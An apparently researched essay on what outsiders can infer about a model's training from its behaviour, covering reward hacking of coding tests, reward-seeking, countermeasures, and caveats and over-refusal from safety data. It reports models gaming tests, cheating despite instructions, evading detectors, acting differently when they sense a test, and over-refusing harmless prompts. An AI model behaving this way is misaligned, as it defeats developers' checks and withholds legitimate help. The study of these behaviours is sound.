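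The same observation is more useful for judging whether cheating could earn a reward in training, which depends on how weak the tests were and whether the developer penalized cheats. Suppose the observer thinks it 50% likely that hard-coded answers earned full reward, and thinks special-casing is four times as likely if they did as if they didn't. Seeing special-casing then raises the probability that hard-coded answers earned full reward to 80%.

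An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, supports this distinction. Researchers used GRPO to train copies of the model on programming problems and rewarded code that passed the tests. The prompt named the function that would run those tests. In some runs, the model could replace that function by defining its own with the same name. The replacement might check only a few cases whose answers the model had hard-coded, or check nothing.

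Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Copies trained with the loophole cheated in about 79%, and copies trained on the same problems without it cheated in about 0%. Both groups earned rewards for passing tests, so the loophole caused the difference. However, these models cheated by replacing the test function, and special-casing may respond somewhat differently.

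### Learning to cheat from examples and documents

A model can also learn to cheat by imitating examples, even if no tests are run during training. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites it among several studies in which such habits spread to unrelated tasks. Distillation, which trains a model on an older model's answers, could have a similar effect if those answers include hard-coded ones that nobody filtered out.

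The habit of cheating spreads further in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each of which works against a deliberately flawed grading program. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

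The two models were trained on the same examples and had similar success when asked to cheat, but the training left very different traces in their behavior. If an outsider gave a model ten problems and the attempts were independent, a model that cheats 25% of the time would answer all ten honestly about 6% of the time, compared with about 60% for a model that cheats 5% of the time. Ten honest answers would therefore be good evidence against this training in GPT-OSS but poor evidence against it in Qwen.

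EleutherAI also found that 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly in reinforcement learning, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Yet the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the loophole experiment learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run without a countermeasure. The training environments may explain the difference. In the loophole experiment, one exploit worked on every problem, and the prompt named the function to replace. EleutherAI's problems had many different exploits, some of them difficult. A model family that is slow to learn cheating in one environment may therefore learn it quickly in another.

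Documents that describe cheating can prepare a model to cheat later. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks it could exploit. Rogero recounts that learning to cheat made the model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Because the model was also rewarded for cheating, this result doesn't show that the documents alone would have made it cheat.

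The two causes can combine, as in the hard problem from the previous section, where training raised the share of lookup tables from 1% to 46%. If the model had started with a 0.01% chance of writing a lookup table, the same reward would have raised that chance to less than 1%. Two developers with identical tests could therefore release very different models if only one of them pretrained on text with many descriptions of cheating.

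### The task, the prompt and other agents

The circumstances of a test can change how often a model cheats, even with the same weights. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder and the agent software was different.

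Obstacles also affect whether a model cheats. Rogero describes agents that escalate when a developer blocks one route to the answers. If they can't find leaked answers on the web, they may decode them from a benchmark's source code or look for copies on other sites. Impossible problems can also bring out a tendency to cheat that would rarely show in ordinary work.

METR also tested whether o3 cheated because nobody had told it not to. The researchers chose a task in which o3 had to speed up a program for training language models, and added one of four instructions to the prompt. They ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reprints the results:

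| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs out of 20, so the test can't show whether any instruction helped a little. But a plain prohibition should have stopped o3 from cheating if the main cause was that the original prompt left the rules unclear. O3 also seemed to understand the request. After it produced a cheating plan on another task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR takes such behavior as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training.

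This result covers one model on one task, and METR counted plans to cheat rather than completed cheats. Other tests of o3 had similar results. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that o3 cheated the most of five models across four scenarios, often despite instructions not to. Some later models respond better to such instructions. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, cheated about half as often on impossible problems when Anthropic told it not to.

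A prompt can also encourage cheating without asking for it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty record of teammates' work and no information about how the system accepted code. Among agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. An outsider who includes such a statement in a test may greatly increase the cheating they are trying to measure.

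Seeing other agents' work had an even larger effect. Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid counted code as cheating if it named particular test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed the test file, so the measure is close to special-casing.

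All the agents were released models with fixed weights, so differences in reward can't explain these differences in behavior. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, or they may have used the record as an example of a method that worked. Both explanations have some support, since adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

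The effect lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. An outsider who wants to learn about training should therefore start each trial in a new conversation and hide other agents' submissions.

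Training still affects how a model responds to such a record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but the experiment can't show which part of that training was responsible.

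### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn a general strategy of working out what a grader wants and providing it, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which only requires that an unintended action score highly. A simple game-playing program can exploit a scoring rule without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could hard-code the tests but write an honest solution because it expects a grader to catch the cheat.

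When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the developer's wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

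The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model had become far more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. The released o3 went through further training.

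Training on cheats can have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues used a version of GPT-OSS 120B that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing this model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

A reward for passing tests doesn't always produce this result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect.

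The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. Working out what a grader checks can increase reward on almost any task, while a trick for one test format helps only in that format. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help show whether a cheating habit grew because a specific loophole was rewarded or because the model had become generally attentive to graders.

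If a model cheats because it seeks reward, it might use a cheat that training never rewarded. Meinke's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Meinke argues that training surely never rewarded such an attack, so the models must have generalized from pursuing high scores. But according to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months before the attack while OpenAI continued to train them, which may have reinforced similar behavior. On either account, an outsider can't reliably infer the loopholes in the developer's tests from the particular cheat a model uses.

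### How the habit can disappear while the reward stays

Developers can reduce cheating without giving up the test reward. The loophole experiment compared several ways to do this, with three training runs for each. A *penalty* subtracts points from an answer that a detector flags as cheating. *Screening* leaves flagged answers out of the training update.

| Training with the test reward | Cheating afterward |
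|---|---|
| Loophole closed | About 0% |
| Loophole open, no countermeasure | 79% |
| Loophole open, penalty from a perfect detector | About 0% |
| Loophole open, screening by a perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Loophole open, penalty from a detector that is right 90% of the time | 15%, with one of three runs learning to cheat |
| Loophole open, penalty from a detector that reads the model's internal activity | 0% |

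When the detector was perfect, models trained with either countermeasure solved problems without cheating at least as well as models trained without the loophole. An outsider testing these models would see them solve problems well and without cheating, and couldn't tell that some had been trained with the loophole open.

The arithmetic of the reward explains how a detector that is right 90% of the time can fail. An honest but wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.5 points, and an answer that passed the tests earned 3.5. The penalty was 3 points, so a cheat that the detector caught earned 0.5. On average, a cheat therefore earned

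0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points,

which is more than the 0.5 for failing honestly. Leaving aside honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, the penalty would have to exceed 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 points, to make cheating the worse choice. The detector's overall accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, either. The one that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80% of the time during training, but no run with its penalty learned to cheat.

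In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, or even asks for it, then removes that text before release. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat only when it has permission. Rogero reports that Anthropic used this method successfully to limit how much cheating led to other misbehavior, although researchers don't understand well why it works. In the loophole experiment, it gave only partial protection against cheating itself. Once the researchers removed the prompt, the model rarely cheated in some runs but cheated almost all the time in others. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

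In all but one of the inoculated runs, the model learned to cheat during training and was rewarded for it. A run where inoculation worked would therefore badly mislead an outsider, because the released model would seldom cheat even though its training tests were weak and its developer had rewarded cheating throughout.

Countermeasures can also hide cheating instead of removing it. METR warns that penalizing detected cheats can teach a model to cheat more subtly, so closer checks are needed when blatant cheating stops. The loophole experiment may be an example. In runs where the model learned to cheat despite a detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became unusually long, and the detector, itself a language model, was worse at spotting cheats in long answers.

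Later training can remove cheating in some settings but not others. Rogero reports that when Anthropic trained its cheating model on human feedback, the model stopped misbehaving in casual chats but still misbehaved in more complex tasks. A tester who only chatted with that model would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

### Interpreting an honest result

These countermeasures make honest behavior weaker evidence of sound tests. Suppose an outsider running trials would see special-casing in 80% of models trained on weak tests without a countermeasure and in 10% of models trained on sound tests. If no developer used countermeasures, an absence of special-casing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and would lower the probability of weak tests from 50% to 18%.

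Suppose half of the developers with weak tests penalize cheating, and this lowers their models' chance of special-casing to the same 10%. The chance of seeing no special-casing from a model trained on weak tests then rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The ratio becomes 0.61, and the probability of weak tests falls only to 38%.

A model that doesn't cheat in one set of trials may cheat in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, so its cheating rate in that setting is unlikely to be above about 4%. But it used planted shortcuts in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark. Vaid's instructions prohibited special-casing and gave the model an honest way to stop, which may partly explain the low rate.

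Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 in a prompt that users and a grader had conflicting preferences, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the users preferred. A model in an outsider's trial could likewise recognize an obvious shortcut as a test and avoid it. To check for this, a tester could give the model equivalent tasks with and without signs that someone will inspect its code. If the model special-cases mainly when inspection seems unlikely, its honest answers elsewhere depend on it expecting cheating to be caught, and they are weak evidence about whether its training tests were sound.

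## Do formulaic caveats show that a model was trained on many refusals?

Formulaic caveats are weak evidence that a model's preference data contained many refusals. Training on refusals can produce caveats, but researchers have seen very different amounts of over-refusal after training on the same set of refusals, and some data designed to reduce refusals trains models to add caveats. Other kinds of hedging respond to different rewards, so an outsider also has to separate them from safety caveats.

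### Three habits that look like hedging

Safety caveats warn about risky subjects, and epistemic hedges express doubt about the answer itself. A third habit is the *vague answer*, such as "Many people tolerate the combination well, though others may not" in reply to a question about taking two painkillers together. It says so little that it can hardly be wrong. One reply may contain all three, and an outsider who counts them together will mix up the effects of several rewards.

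Refusals divide in a similar way. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) separate refusals of requests a model should not fulfill from refusals of requests it cannot fulfill, for instance because it lacks the information. They sorted more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets into 16 categories.

Most experiments on safety data measure refusals, not caveats, and they differ in how they count refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses most warnings attached to a full answer. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to judge each reply and counts partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply.

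### How a model learns to react to a word

Suppose the word "kill" appears in the prompts of 1,000 preference pairs, and labelers preferred the refusal in 980 of them because nearly all the prompts were harmful. A reward model that relied only on that word would predict the labelers' choices 98% of the time. The best-fitting score gap in favor of refusing would be log(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9 points. With β = 0.5, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a refusal by about 2,400. An assistant that originally refused to explain how to kill a Linux process 1% of the time would now refuse 96% of the time.

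Now suppose the developer adds 200 pairs in which the question about killing something is harmless and labelers preferred the helpful answer. Even if the reward model still responded only to the word, the assistant would refuse only 17% of the time. The data would contain the same number of refusals as before.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They blame too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

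The labeling procedure contributed to these stock replies. Crowd workers who were trying to provoke the model picked the *more harmful* of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A line like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Stock replies therefore depend on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which a developer can change without removing any refusals from the preference data.

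The effect of that balance depends on model size. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, a reward model with 13 million parameters became 7.4% less accurate at predicting which answers labelers found helpful, while one with 52 billion parameters became 1.5% less accurate.

### Varying the amount of safety data

Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes six versions trained on about 900,000 helpfulness samples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. Meta tested them on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. False refusals rose from 15% to 27% as the share of safety data grew. On ordinary prompts, they rose from one to eight, still only about 0.05% of those prompts.

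A false refusal on a borderline prompt was thus 1.8 times as likely at the highest rate as at the lowest. An observer who thought those two designs equally likely would, after seeing one such refusal, put the probability of the highest rate at 64%. On ordinary prompts the ratio was about 8, but an outsider might need thousands of prompts to see one refusal. More recent models also rarely refuse ordinary questions. *TRIDENT* (2025) reports false refusal rates below 1% for every general-purpose model it covers, on 2,000 safe questions in each of law, finance and medicine.

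One of Meta's examples suggests that a small amount of safety data produces caveats and a larger amount produces refusals. A user asks for spicy jokes to tell at a comedy roast. With no safety data, the model supplies jokes. With 1% or 10% of the safety data, it also tells the user not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it opens with a refusal and then offers milder jokes, and with 50% or 100%, it declines and recommends respectful humor. If other prompts follow this pattern, a caveat attached to a full answer is a sign of light safety training, because heavy training would have replaced the answer with a refusal.

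In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples was enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts, which included questions about killing weeds and shooting photos.

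Safety examples made up about 9% of the largest mixture in that experiment and about 10% of Meta's, yet the false refusal rates were over 50% and 27%, respectively. The base models, training and test prompts all differed. An outsider comparing two released models faces the same differences, so they can't infer the amount of safety data from a refusal rate.

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) reports that over-refusal was minimal early in training and worsened as training continued. Developers may also need different amounts of safety data to make different models equally safe. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models.

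### Varying the wording of refusals

Kim and Kim kept the number of safety examples at 256 and changed only how the replies were written. A typical safety reply opens with a stock refusal and then explains why the request is harmful. They trained copies of a model on different versions of these replies, along with 1,024 general instructions. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

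| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

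Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced false refusals, with a small loss of safety on one of the harmful sets. The trend was the same with larger safety datasets. The friendly opening did almost as much damage as the refusal, even though it doesn't hint at danger. Any fixed opening seems to make the model associate superficial features of the prompt with a set response.

In another version, the replies opened with a refusal only when the harmful prompt contained a chosen word, which was true of about 51 of the 256 examples. Tying refusals to "steal" lowered compliance with harmless prompts containing that word from 64% to 52%, and tying them to "shoot" lowered it from 88% to 72%. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when refusals were tied to that word but also fell to 42% when they were tied to any of the other four. Each percentage comes from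 50 prompts, so a 12-point drop is six prompts.

When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on reasons still warned that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and it recommended professional help. A developer could therefore remove every stock refusal from the safety data and still release a model that gives formulaic warnings.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It increased the share of safety examples that included an explicit reflection on the request from 0% to 100%. False refusals became less common, while safety and general performance stayed about the same.

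### Varying the harmless examples

Xue and colleagues held the refusals constant and changed the data around them. They use the term *refusal trigger* for the harmless wording left after the harmful part of a training prompt is removed. For example, the trigger for a prompt about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents is a question about how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally.

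Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused about 4% of such triggers. It refused 71% after supervised training that gave the harmful examples 20% of the weight, and 100% when those examples had all the weight. Rewriting the triggers to share less with the original prompts lowered the 71% refusal rate to 45%.

The researchers then compared two sets of harmless examples. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and the other had 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. The harmful prompts and refusals were the same in both cases.

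| | Before safety training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused general questions | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused school math problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused database questions | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Refused hard borderline questions | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Answered harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

Both models in this experiment trained on the same refusals, but one refused 96% of math problems and the other refused 1%. An outsider who saw only those rates might wrongly conclude that the first model's developer had used far more refusals. The matched examples did make the second model somewhat less safe, since it answered more harmful requests.

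The training method also affected which questions the model refused. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with the Alpaca data, the model refused no math problems and 7% of general questions, but still refused 98% of the hard borderline questions. Refusing to do arithmetic might therefore suggest supervised training on refusals, although one comparison on one model is weak evidence.

### Caveats from other parts of training

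Much of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Even if an outsider could show that training on refusals caused a caveat, those refusals might have been examples for the model to imitate rather than preference data.

Preference data can also affect a model through imitation. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public preference data and tested them after each stage. Most of the drop in truthfulness and the rise in agreement with stereotypes appeared after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, before PPO or DPO began. The study didn't measure caveats, but it shows why it matters which training stage used the data.

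These results support Lambert's objection to blaming over-refusal on "too much RLHF". The same method gives very different results depending on the data and the developer's guidelines. The guidelines alone can create caveats. For Llama 2, Meta listed medical, financial and legal advice among the risky subjects and told annotators to address any immediate safety concern, explain the risks, and then give further information if possible. For Llama 3, Meta wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and checked that all new safety data followed it.

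A rubric for an AI judge can reward caveats more directly. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge is instructed to check whether a response gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". A model trained on this judge's scores could improve them by adding "please consult a professional" to its answers, without refusing anything.

Some caveats come from attempts to reduce refusals. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides training data for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Each reply in the data distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one, explains why the other is a concern, and closes by urging caution. Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama-3 8B's share of useful replies on the paper's test from 57% to 99%. A reply that answered only in part and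 included a warning could still count as useful, so a model could score very well while adding caveats constantly.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested 29 released models on about 1,100 harmless prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 models gave partial, cautious answers to roughly 30% to 40% of them. OpenAI's GPT models did so for less than 15%, and more often either refused outright or complied fully. Stock caveats and stock refusals are therefore separate behaviors, and a developer's models may often produce one but rarely the other.

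OpenAI later changed its own approach. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe safety training that judges the answer instead of the apparent intent behind the question. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A reply also counts as helpful if it explains a refusal well or suggests a safe alternative.

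Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests an alternative might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. This reward favors refusals that explain and redirect over bare refusals.

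OpenAI gives the example of a question about the circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge. Its older model o3, trained with refusals, answered in full when the question sounded technical and refused when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give specifications for the technical version, referred the user to fire regulations and a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered to draft a checklist. An outsider could take that reply as a sign that GPT-5 was trained on many refusals.

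Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their type of safety training. On about 9,000 prompts, the safe-completion model was safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on other requests. The graders scored safety and helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't show how many caveats each model wrote. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to explain refusals and offer safer alternatives. Caveats in a recent model are therefore even less likely to mean that its developer rewarded bare refusals.

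### Why common rewards discourage admitting uncertainty

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining always scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever it has any chance of being right. If a model can't tell such questions apart and initially abstains on half of them, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, which reduces abstention to 12%.

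In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine one model that always signals uncertainty correctly and never invents facts, and a second that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. The second scores higher on any test with right-or-wrong grading. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited tests such as GPQA, SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro all grade this way. Developers use benchmarks to decide which version of a model is better, although benchmarks aren't themselves rewards. A unit-test reward of 1 or 0 also favors guessing, since an honest admission of failure scores no higher than broken code.

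Preference data can also discourage models from expressing uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people who label preference data are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favor answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

Preference training doesn't always make models less truthful. Bai and colleagues told their labelers that lying isn't helpful, and their models improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Li and colleagues trained smaller models on data from the same project, and accuracy on that test fell by 25% on average. An outsider can't infer from overconfidence alone that labelers rewarded it.

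A developer can reverse the incentive to guess by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the guess with a 20% chance scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain unless its chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this type, with separate scores for correct answers, invented ones and abstentions.

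Rewards can also train a model to state how confident it is. Suppose the model gives a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the grader adds

−(c − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns −0.65 on average, and claiming 20% earns −0.16, which is the best possible result. Damani and colleagues (2025) add a term like this to a reward for correctness in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

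Common rewards discourage epistemic hedges, so a model that hedges mostly when it is wrong was probably trained to do so on purpose. The training needn't have used a reward. Von Recum and colleagues describe earlier researchers who built fine-tuning data from questions a model couldn't answer, and found that the ability to decline such questions carried over to other tasks.

A lack of hedges is much less informative, partly because confident errors can begin in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later rewards may fail to correct this. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

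### Vague answers

Vague answers can earn high scores from a judge who rates the overall impression. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human raters, and in one set of answers they replaced specific information with broad statements that touched on many points. The reward models chose these vaguer versions more often than people did. A language model's vagueness can therefore come from a reward model's errors, even when labelers prefer specific answers.

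A reward for exact answers has the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues compare "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A grader that accepts only the exact date gives the vague answer no credit, so it favors guessing a specific date. But one that only subtracts points for false statements favors the vague answer, because it is more likely to be true.

Formulaic caveats can also come from *context distillation*, a form of safety training. For Llama 2, Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before dangerous prompts, collected the replies, and fine-tuned the model on them with the instruction removed. Meta found that this could make replies vague. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's elephant meant that its members were fat and lazy, the model originally explained that the symbol came from a cartoonist,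 Thomas Nast. After context distillation, it discussed stereotypes and respectful dialogue without explaining the elephant.

Meta limited the damage by keeping a distilled reply only if its safety reward model scored it above the original. Vague replies could still pass this filter, because a reply can score well for safety and be of little use. If a model's answers are vague mainly on sensitive subjects, an outsider has some reason to suspect safety training. A reward model that measures quality poorly would explain vagueness on every subject at least as well as safety training would.

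### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured one kind of caveat across several generations of models. They gave the models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the replies for phrases warning that the model could not replace professional advice. For the written questions, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

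If caveats tracked the number of refusals in training, this fall would suggest that developers had almost stopped training models to refuse. They hadn't. OpenAI's safe-completion training, for example, still teaches a model to decline requests that it can't fulfill safely. Several other changes could explain the fall:

- Developers may have narrowed their idea of harm. Lambert writes that the industry has moved toward a smaller set of harms and that conspicuous refusals have become less common. A company could drop medical advice from its list of risky subjects and leave its refusals of weapons requests untouched.
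- Labelers or reward models may have come to prefer answers without stock warnings, perhaps because users found them annoying.
- Models have become better at medicine, and a developer may see less need for a warning when answers are usually right.
- Companies may have moved the warning from the model's answer to the website around it.
- Newer models may word their warnings in ways that a search for set phrases misses.

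Only some of these involve a reward, and the study can't separate them. It does show how quickly the baseline can change. Medical disclaimers were common in 2022 but are so rare in 2025 models that finding one suggests a specific cause, such as a system prompt, a written policy or distillation from an older model. Using the 2022 rate to interpret a 2025 model would give the wrong likelihood ratio.

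### Probes for each kind of hedge

An outsider can learn more by changing the question and checking whether the hedge changes. None of these researchers tested how reliably such probes identify a training method, so the interpretations are inferred only from the mechanisms.

To test whether safety caveats are triggered by alarming words or actual danger, a tester could ask how to "kill" a Linux process, how to "stop" one, and how to do something dangerous in bland language. If the warning appears for "kill" but not for "stop", the safety data probably contained too few harmless uses of "kill". If warnings appear on all medical and legal questions, whatever their wording, a written policy or a judge's rubric is a better explanation. Neither result shows how many refusals the developer used in training.

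Testing whether a model's epistemic hedges are informative requires questions with known answers. If the model expresses doubt in 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, its hedges help identify the wrong answers, and its developers probably trained it to hedge this way or at least avoided training the behavior away. If it expresses doubt in 20% of both right and wrong answers, the hedge is a stock phrase that the model may have picked up by imitation, including from another model's answers.

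When a model answers vaguely, the tester can ask for a specific answer. If that answer is correct, the model had the knowledge, and the vagueness came from training or from the prompt. If it is wrong, the vagueness may have hidden a gap in the model's knowledge, which can exist without any reward causing it.

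## What do the cases with a known cause show?

Developers sometimes trace a behavior in a released model to a choice they made in training and publish the explanation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing. In these cases, readers can compare what outsiders could have inferred with what the developer found in its own records, although some developers' explanations are tentative too.

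### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

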